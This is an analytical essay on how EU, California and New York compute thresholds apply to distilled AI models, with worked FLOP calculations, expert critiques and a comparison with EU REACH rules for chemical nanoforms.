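Suppose a company trains a teacher with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes just over 10²⁶ FLOP. The company then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, all written by the teacher, which takes about 10²⁴. (The sizes are invented.)

Writing text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token. The teacher therefore uses 2 × 1 trillion × 1.7 trillion, or 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to write the student's training data. This is more than three times the compute used to train the student, because the teacher is ten times as large. If the company generates ten drafts for each one it keeps, writing the data takes 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

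| Compute | FLOP | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the text the student trains on | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Counts, unless the text is public | Probably doesn't count |
| Writing nine rejected drafts for each one kept | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Counts, unless the text is public | Probably doesn't count |
| Training the teacher | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, if the student is a new model |
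| **Total if the company keeps every draft** | | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total if it keeps one draft in ten** | | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| **Threshold** | | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

In California and New York, the student model is a hundred times below the threshold however the company makes its data. In the EU, it is below the threshold if the company keeps every draft and above it if the company keeps one in ten. It crosses the threshold when the company generates about 2.6 drafts for each one it keeps.

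Making the student smaller barely lowers the EU total. If the company trained a student of 10 billion parameters on the same text, the training would take 10²³ FLOP, but generating the text would still take 3.4 × 10²⁴. Counting synthetic data therefore does more to bring small students within the AI Act than counting their own training.

The old New York clause probably would not have covered this student. Training it and generating its training data, not counting rejected drafts, would cost about $3 million at Heim and Koessler's prices and about $4.4 million at Pistillo and Villalobos's price, both below the $5 million minimum. At the lower price, the teacher would also not have met the original law's $100 million test, so the clause could not have applied.

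### Who distils the teacher

The European Commission treats all of a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's life, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a company distils its own model and the student counts as a version of the teacher, the student shares the teacher's classification, however much compute its own training used.

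*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concluded that a smaller variant's training compute includes the original's. This conflicts with the guidelines' annex, which excludes the parent's training compute even when the parent and the student are the same model. The rule that later development counts as part of the same model better supports the post's conclusion, but the guidelines don't say whether it applies to a student trained from scratch. A company in this position would be wise to ask the EU's AI Office before relying on the total of 4.4 × 10²⁴.

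If another company buys the teacher's texts through a paid service and trains the student, the in-house rule does not apply, and the student is a new model with a new provider. At 10²⁴ FLOP it is still above the 10²³ criterion, so the company has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The company is exempt from most of the documentation if it releases the student under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters.

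The buyer should still count the 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate the texts, because the guidelines make no exception for compute on someone else's machines. The buyer may not know how large the teacher is, in which case it has to estimate this compute. If someone has already published the same texts, the buyer can leave that compute out, and its total falls to 10²⁴ FLOP even though the student is the same.

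Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this teacher, that limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rule will exclude most fine-tuning. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is ten times lower than the limit for this teacher when its compute is known.

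California's rule can treat two companies differently even when they use the same amount of compute. One company fine-tunes a published model, originally trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, using another 10²⁴ FLOP. The result is above the threshold because the rule counts the original training as well as the fine-tuning. The other company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student from scratch on text generated by the same model, and stays far below the threshold. New York's revenue requirement would exempt both companies if they were small.

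### The EU's power to reach models below 10²⁵

Under the AI Act, a student below the compute threshold would still qualify as having high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Such a student would be hard to find, because the guidelines require a developer to notify the Commission only if the model crosses the threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model with systemic risk. Its developer could therefore owe the duties that come with high-impact capabilities without having to tell anyone that the student exists.

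The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) without new legislation by the Parliament and the governments.

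Designation is the best provision in any of the three laws for covering a capable small model, because it depends on what the model can do. But the Commission has to evaluate models one at a time, and it first needs a reason to examine a particular model. For large models, it can rely on the threshold instead.

### How much capability a unit of compute produces

The evidence that developers can save compute is strong, but estimates of how much vary enormously. Pistillo and Villalobos collected results for several techniques, and Heim and Koessler cite a further range for improvements made after the main training run:

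| Technique | Reported saving or gain | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Up to 2.5 times less compute | Students and ordinary models with equal performance |
| Kickstarting (training an agent with help from trained agents) | 9.6 times fewer steps | Agents that learn by trial and error |
| Reusing an earlier agent's training | 10–15 times less compute to match it, 2–5 times less to surpass it | Agents that learn by trial and error |
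| Expanding a small model into a larger one | 1.3 to 4 times less compute | Language and image models |
| Fine-tuning and other later improvements | Equivalent to 5–20 times more compute | Various models and tasks |

From such results, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a working figure of about a tenfold saving in training compute for distilled and similarly reused models. This is at the high end for distillation. Several of their examples concern the student model's size rather than its training compute. They also cite a student, MiniMA, trained with 50 times less compute than its teacher, but such a saving means little unless the student performs as well as the teacher. They acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings in compute.

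The best-known early result of distillation was DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Both models were tiny by present standards, and researchers tested them on language exercises such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The result showed that distillation works, but regulators can't use it to judge how close a student model in 2026 comes to its teacher on long or dangerous tasks.

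In a 2023 explainer that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, Kyle Miller and Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington wrote that smaller distilled models generally performed worse than large proprietary ones. One reason is that a student trains only on the outputs its developer collects. If those are mostly maths solutions, the student may nearly match the teacher in maths but remain much weaker elsewhere, so a single percentage of retained capability can be misleading.

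By 2025, distillation was standard practice among leading developers. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, though it trained the medium one alongside Behemoth. Microsoft's phi-4 relied heavily on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, which Epoch describes as a relatively extreme case. Companies distill models mainly because small models are cheaper and faster to run.

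Like distillation, reasoning training can make a model more capable with little extra compute. The developer has the model attempt problems and rewards it for correct answers. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI trained this way and which also spends longer on each answer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a maths benchmark. Epoch thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same compute used for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

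The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used, Epoch isn't certain that o1-high was based on GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from longer answers. A result from the Chinese company DeepSeek is easier to interpret because it follows a single model through training. Reasoning training raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American maths competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

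A newer model can also need less total training compute than the one before it. Epoch separately estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. A regulator who judged the two models' capabilities by compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Reasoning training may not remain a small share of training compute. Epoch AI found that the compute used for it had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, reasoning training would have gone from a tenth of pre-training compute to about the same amount within half a year. Its growth would then have to slow because developers would run out of chips. Since EU developers count reasoning training towards the 10²⁵ threshold, this growth will push some models over it that pre-training alone would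 have left below.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. In their account, more compute lowers a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually make it more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, but each of these links is imperfect. Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

Compute thresholds have supporters despite their limits because regulators need a measure they can apply early. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and developers can tune a model to do well or badly on a particular test.

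The paper therefore proposes using compute only to select models for closer examination. Developers whose models cross the threshold would have inexpensive duties, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. The paper compares this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

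The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. She also wrote that many improvements greatly raise a model's performance without adding to its training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for. Under both the EU law and the since-revoked American executive order of 2023, compute mostly determined which models a company had to examine and report on, but did not decide how dangerous they were.

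Heim and Koessler's reply deals well with harmless large models, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary evaluation. It deals less well with dangerous small models, because those the filter misses never reach the later, better tests that could correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

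Distillation gives the defence of compute thresholds some extra support, because a strong student usually needs a strong teacher. If the teacher crossed the threshold, its developer has already evaluated it, and the results give a rough idea of what a student could do. This support is weaker when the teacher is outside the law's reach. Evaluating a teacher also doesn't show whether its safeguards, such as refusing to help with weapons, survive in a student that someone else has trained.

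### Efficiency and a fixed threshold

Dean Ball made a different argument against thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. American banking law applies stricter rules to banks above a certain size, and banks generally want to grow. AI companies, however, already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. As an example, Ball cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth as many parameters.

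He thought this left regulators with two bad choices. If they kept raising the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they left it alone, cheaper chips would bring much of the industry above it. He preferred to adapt existing laws and develop voluntary testing standards, although he was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

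Heim and Koessler answer that a developer can't simply use less compute and keep the same capabilities, because with a given method, less compute produces a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed, but they arrive gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. The record partly supports them. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year after 2010, despite its cost, because developers spent their savings on larger models.

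That growth shows that leading developers will keep crossing the threshold, but it is not evidence about the companies trailing them, which were Ball's main concern. Heim and Koessler concede that it is unclear even whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Better methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and evidence that existing models are harmless are reasons to raise it. The Commission can do either, but it has to decide which consideration matters more.

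Ball also argued that the largest companies already took safety seriously, so a law that covered only them would add little. This is a weak argument against requiring evaluations, because a company that already runs them loses little by having to report the results, and a regulator can't tell from outside which companies run them well.

### What the totals leave out

Epoch AI takes a position between the two sides. It mainly objects that a single total counts every operation equally, although an operation spent on reasoning training may add far more capability than one spent on pre-training. Even a perfectly measured total would therefore be a poor way to rank models. Updating the threshold would not be enough, because nobody knows how much each training method contributes or how the methods interact.

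The Commission tells developers to exclude from the total any compute used to train distillation teachers and "reward models", which score another model's answers during reasoning training. OpenAI researchers credited reward models with helping to win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Heim and Koessler recommended a narrower count of pre-training alone, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and companies repeated it too often for regulators to keep track. Reasoning training has since grown, which makes that advice look dated and the Commission's broader count better justified.

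A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools, such as software for running code, than without them. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a model can also make up for less training by doing more work on each request, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a student model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform some tasks about as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

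Having a model make many attempts at each request might be too expensive to offer to many users, because the cost recurs every time. This limits ordinary commercial use more than it limits a single determined user, who may need only a few good answers. Small students are also cheaper to run. In the worked example, a token from the student costs a tenth as much as one from the teacher, so ten attempts by the student cost the same as one attempt of the same length by the teacher.

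Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful because developers plan their compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably keep coming from the largest compute budgets. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing, or regulating by company or by application. Regulating by company would avoid the question of whether a distilled model counts as a new model, because the duties would apply to everything the company makes. However, it would not help when a small company distils a large one's model.

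### Counting rules for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds but change how companies apply them to reused models. They worry about a company that trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never sells it, and releases only a small student model. The Commission's later guidelines partly address this case, since they treat a model as on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product the company sells. A teacher kept only to produce commercial students might therefore count as on the market.

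They propose two remedies for distillation. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or they could lower the threshold for students by the estimated saving of about ten times. For the student in the worked example, assuming the company keeps every draft, the results are as follows:

| Rule | EU threshold | Student covered in the EU? | US threshold | Student covered in the US? |
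|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 10²⁵ | No, at 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | No, at 10²⁴ |
| Threshold ten times lower for students | 10²⁴ | Yes | 10²⁵ | No |
| Any student of a teacher above the threshold | None | Yes | None | Yes |

The lower threshold is easier to apply, because the company needs to know only its own compute and whether it used a teacher. But it depends on how much compute distillation saves, which the evidence puts at about two to more than ten times. Covering every student avoids that estimate but would include many harmless models. For example, a company that trained a student to sort customer complaints, using texts from a very large teacher, would have to do the same evaluation as the developer of a general assistant.

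The authors argue that the burden would be manageable because, by their count, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2024. They admit that distillation is cheap enough that this number could rise quickly, and mention Orca, which a team of six distilled from ChatGPT and GPT-4. A minimum cost like the one in the original RAISE Act would exclude the smallest projects, but would also have excluded the student model in the worked example.

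Either rule would be hard to enforce against a company that distils a model without permission. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used, which is one of Heim and Koessler's main reasons for trusting the measure, but the chips' records don't show where the training text came from. The teacher model's owner has better evidence because it can see who bought unusually large amounts of text. None of the three laws' compute definitions requires the owner to report this to a regulator.

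## Where the comparison between nanoforms and small AI models holds and where it fails

REACH and the AI laws both base how much a company must disclose on a quantity from its own records, which is tonnes for REACH and training compute for the AI laws. Critics of both complain that something small can do more harm than its quantity suggests. Several writers have drawn on chemical law or nanotechnology to think about AI rules, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between nanoforms and small or distilled models. The comparison is therefore an untested analogy that rests on the two sets of laws and the evidence behind them.

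### What earlier writers compared

The earliest comparison with REACH is Leigh Dodds's blog essay *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), which Dodds called a thought experiment. It starts from the principle of "no data no market", under which a company has to supply safety data before it can sell a substance. Dodds asked what would happen if developers of well-defined applications, such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles, had to register their systems, test them by agreed methods, and share data and costs.

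Dodds selected systems by application and proposed no equivalent of the one-tonne threshold, so the quantity gap does not arise. The information gap could still arise, because a company may rely on a jointly funded test of a system unlike its own, as registrants did when they submitted tests on coarse powder for a nanoform.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares AI thresholds with thresholds in many other laws. For example, the American Clean Air Act requires a chemical plant to get a permit if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The report classes both tons emitted and training compute as measures of cost. The match is loose, because tons emitted measure what reaches the air, while training compute measures what a developer put into making the model.

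Heim and Koessler liken compute thresholds to a screening step at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where ecological risk assessors first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a fuller assessment only if it does. This fits the purpose of a compute threshold better, since both are simple tests that lead to more thorough ones. But training compute doesn't show how many people use a model, whereas a concentration reflects how much of the contaminant is present and could cause harm.

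Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* collects lessons from eight fields, including nanoscience, for which Jennifer Dionne wrote the case study. From the nanoscience and genome-editing cases, Microsoft concludes that risk thresholds are hard to set in the abstract, and that risks become easier to assess once someone applies the technology to a particular use. Microsoft develops AI, so it has a stake in who bears the duties. Still, titanium dioxide supports its conclusion, because a worker who empties sacks of it faces a much higher risk than someone in a painted room.

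The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* criticises AI policymakers for consulting mainly executives and technical experts, whereas nanotechnology programmes had involved a wider public. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, but not with industrial chemicals.

### The two gaps in AI terms

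A student model below a compute threshold is in much the same position as firm B's 0.9 tonnes of nanoform. In the worked example, a company that buys a teacher's texts and trains a student on them reaches 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the EU's counting rules. This is below 10²⁵, so the company normally doesn't have to assess the model for serious risks. The gap in the EU's AI rules is narrower than the one in REACH, because a company above 10²³ FLOP still has to document its model, while firm B doesn't have to register its nanoform at all.

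The information gap appears when a company releases a large model with several smaller versions and tests only the large one for safety. Suppose a developer finds that a teacher model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, then distils it using only maths solutions and computer code. The student's training data may contain no refusals, so it could refuse far less often, though it might also be too weak to give useful help. Until the student is tested, users can learn as little about it from the teacher's result as ECHA could learn about a nanoform from a test on coarse powder.

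Small modifications can cause a similar problem. A coating adds little weight to a particle but can change its toxicity, and fine-tuning can change a model using little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation.

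However, they also cite a case in which one kind of fine-tuning drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. A rule with a minimum quantity would not cover it. REACH has no such minimum for nanoforms, since a registrant has to describe any surface treatment, however thin.

### Tonnage tracks exposure, and training compute does not

The amount of powder a firm makes limits how many people its product can reach. If a tin of paint needs half a gram of firm B's nanoform (an invented figure), 900 kilograms is enough for 1.8 million tins. To sell two million tins in a year, the firm has to make a tonne, and then it has to register, so the threshold applies to companies as their products spread.

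Training a student takes 10²⁴ FLOP however many people use it. A company can copy the finished model without further training, and if it publishes the parameters, anyone else can copy it too. Running the model takes more compute as more people use it, but none of the three AI laws counts that compute towards its threshold, so a developer could gain a hundred million users without getting any closer to 10²⁵ FLOP.

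The two thresholds therefore measure different parts of risk. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure and ignores potency, while training compute is a rough guide to capability, the nearest thing a model has to potency, and ignores exposure. Critics of REACH could say that legislators had left potency out, but critics of compute thresholds need different evidence, because they have to argue that legislators chose a poor measure of it. Legislators also excused small tonnages on the ground that little of the product would reach anyone, and they can't excuse small models for that reason.

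The nearest AI equivalent of tonnage is the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. The AI Act lists reach among the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Röttger and colleagues propose that larger providers report their monthly user numbers.

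Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation, or repeats gender stereotypes in its stories, has little effect in one conversation but could shift opinion across millions. A model doesn't have to be highly capable to do this, so a popular distilled model could pose the risk even if it was much weaker than the model it was distilled from.

Röttger and colleagues think these harms are almost certainly happening now but are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. User numbers are a much worse guide to weapons risks, because a single malicious user may be enough to cause harm. Tonnage has no useful AI equivalent for these risks, and a regulator needs to know what the model can do.

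The critics' argument about spread partly applies to distilled AI models. A small tonnage of a nanoform can go into many products. Companies also have a reason to put a distilled model into many products, because it costs little to run, although it may do some jobs less well than a stronger model.

### A student usually trails its teacher

A nanoform can be more harmful than an equal weight of the bulk form, as ultrafine titanium dioxide was in rats. The closest AI equivalent is capability per unit of training compute, which is also higher for a distilled model than for an ordinary one.

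But people use whole models, and a distilled student model usually performs worse than its teacher, so tests on the teacher set a rough upper limit on what the student can do. Tests on a bulk substance set no such limit on the hazards of its nanoforms. Coarse carbon powder, for example, lacks the long fibres that make some nanotubes dangerous. On this point, the information gap is less serious for AI than for nanomaterials.

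A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos note that an agent trained by kickstarting can surpass the agents that helped to train it, and a developer can keep training a distilled student by other methods. Treating the teacher's capabilities as an upper limit on the student's is also useful only if someone has evaluated the teacher.

The limit applies to abilities but not to safeguards, where the comparison with nanoforms holds fairly well. A student model that has learned some of its teacher's chemistry but none of its refusals may be more dangerous in practice than the tested model.

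### Potency stays fixed, but the compute needed for a capability falls

A nanoform that is ten times as potent as its bulk form will still be ten times as potent in 20 years. Toxicologists may revise their estimate of its potency, and companies may invent new nanoforms, but regulators who set a threshold of 100 kilograms for this one would not have to keep lowering it.

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers find more efficient ways to train models. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year (an invented rate). A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take 10²⁵ after about 3.3 years. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, a threshold ten times lower for students, would at first make up for the compute saved by distillation. After 3.3 years, however, a model trained without a teacher would need no more compute than a student had needed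 at the start, and it would fall below the ordinary threshold.

The largest developers keep using more compute, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more large models. It also misses small models that have become capable. REACH has a milder version of the first problem, since a company's volume of a substance can grow past one tonne, but it has nothing like the second.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments need ways to replace the measure used in AI thresholds as well as update the number. The one-tonne threshold has never had this problem because a tonne means the same now as it did in 2007, though critics have always disputed whether the threshold is low enough for nanoforms.

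### When another company makes the small version

Firm A has to report on its 0.4 tonnes of nanoform because REACH adds them to its 600 tonnes of coarse powder. EU rules may have a similar effect when a developer distils its own model, if the student counts as a version of the teacher. Neither system adds up quantities across unrelated companies, which matters more for AI.

If a customer grinds a registered powder into a nanoform, the powder's supplier still has a dossier for it, and the Commission expects one of the two companies to cover the new use. A company that distils someone else's model buys only the text that model produces, and the original developer has no duty to account for the distilled model and may not know that it exists.

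Tonnage is also easier to verify than what AI developers tell regulators, because an inspector can check it against sales and shipping records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to find out whether a developer has used distillation to stay below a threshold.

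Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy can fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cite widespread "null compliance" with an earlier AI rule in New York. ECHA also received far fewer nanoform dossiers in 2020 than it expected, but it had national inventories on which to base that expectation. None of the three AI laws sets up a register of models below its threshold.

### Five remedies compared

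Legislators and their critics have tried or proposed five main remedies for these gaps:

| Remedy | What REACH did | Nearest AI rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the trigger | Kept one tonne, although France separately requires declarations above 100 grams | The Commission can lower 10²⁵, and basic EU duties start at 10²³ | Small companies pay to report on many harmless products |
| Add quantities together | Each company adds up all its forms of a substance | EU developers count fine-tuning and non-public synthetic data | Complicated accounts, and no effect across unrelated companies |
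| Require data on each form | Since 2020, registrants describe and provide data on each nanoform or set of similar nanoforms | EU developers evaluate models with systemic risk, but the status of in-house students is unclear | Repeated tests on versions that may hardly differ |
| Trigger on a property | Particle size and insolubility lead to extra data, but only for registered substances | The EU test of "high-impact capabilities" | Regulators need a reliable measurement, and the product has to exist first |
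| Let a regulator designate | Authorities can investigate a registered substance and demand more data | The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ | Slow work on one product at a time, which needs a reason to start |

The lower the compute threshold, the more testing it requires. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, fewer than 40 above 10²⁴, and hundreds of models above 10²³. These numbers have probably grown since, and a full set of evaluations for every model would be a heavy burden. A lighter option would be to follow France's register, in which small producers declare what they make but don't have to test it. The AI equivalent would be a short notice that names the student model, its teacher and its intended uses. A developer already has most of this information, though a company that distilled a model without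 permission would have a reason not to declare it.

Adding quantities together works best when the law clearly defines which quantities belong together. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included "covered model derivatives", such as copies of a covered model with limited fine-tuning. Grouping derivatives with the original model resembles how REACH treats a nanoform as one form of a substance. Pistillo and Villalobos think the category could have extended to distillation, but a student model trained from scratch isn't obviously a copy of another model.

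Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such rules would cover every student model those developers made. But Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size. Leading AI developers may have few employees, and a large company in another industry might be covered because it was experimenting with AI.

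**Requiring data on each form** is the change the EU made to REACH in 2018, and much of it would suit AI. A developer could be required to state which version it tested and explain why the results apply to the others, as registrants now do when they use data from another form. It could also group similar versions. Many automated tests on a small model need no animals and take far less time than a 90-day inhalation study, so repeating them for each version should cost less than repeating tests for each nanoform. Tests that need human experts would still be expensive. The duty would not apply to a student whose developer is below the threshold, as with firm B under the 2018 amendments.

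**A trigger based on a property** comes closest to what regulators care about. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists capability measures and the setting in which people use a model among the possible elements of a legal definition. But a property that matters can be hard to measure. Bommasani and colleagues ask when a company can know a quantity, how easily it can measure it and whether outsiders can check the result. Their questions about timing and outside checks separate the candidates clearly:

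| Measure | When the company knows it | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes a year | As it makes or imports the material | Inspectors, from business records |
| Training compute | Before training begins | Companies that run the computers |
| Capability tests | After training | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | Researchers, roughly, from surveys and public information |

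Nanomaterials show the risk of defining a category before there is a reliable way to measure it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Commission recommended its definition in 2011, before laboratories had standardised, validated methods for applying it. Different techniques then gave conflicting classifications of identical materials. The EU funded the NanoDefine project, in which 29 partners from 11 countries assessed more than 40 measurement techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures and produced software to help users choose a method.

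Faveri and colleagues consider the project a significant success, but German authorities were still reporting a lack of standardised methods for nanomaterials in 2025. Experts also define the nanoscale differently. Dionne includes anything below 1,000 nanometres, ten times the EU's upper limit.

Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that nanotechnology may be an imperfect guide to generative AI. The comparison is reasonable for capability tests, since Bommasani and colleagues say it is still unsettled which risk evaluations regulators can trust. It is much weaker for training compute, which can be measured by fairly authoritative methods. The AI laws therefore have the opposite problem from the nanomaterial rules, because their threshold uses a quantity that developers can measure quite well but that predicts harm poorly. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as a first filter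 alongside other measures.

The Commission has more power to single out a model under the AI Act than ECHA has to single out a substance under REACH. ECHA can demand extra tests only if a substance is registered and there is specific evidence of a possible risk. The Commission can designate a model of any size and can consider its benchmark results, number of users and other criteria, but it also needs a reason to examine one small model among hundreds.

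If a developer has published the student model or sells access to it, however, the Commission's staff or outside researchers can test it without waiting for the company to supply data. They could screen many small models this way, at least for the capabilities that existing tests measure. For a small-volume nanoform, an authority would first have to find the company and obtain a sample, then wait months for an animal study.
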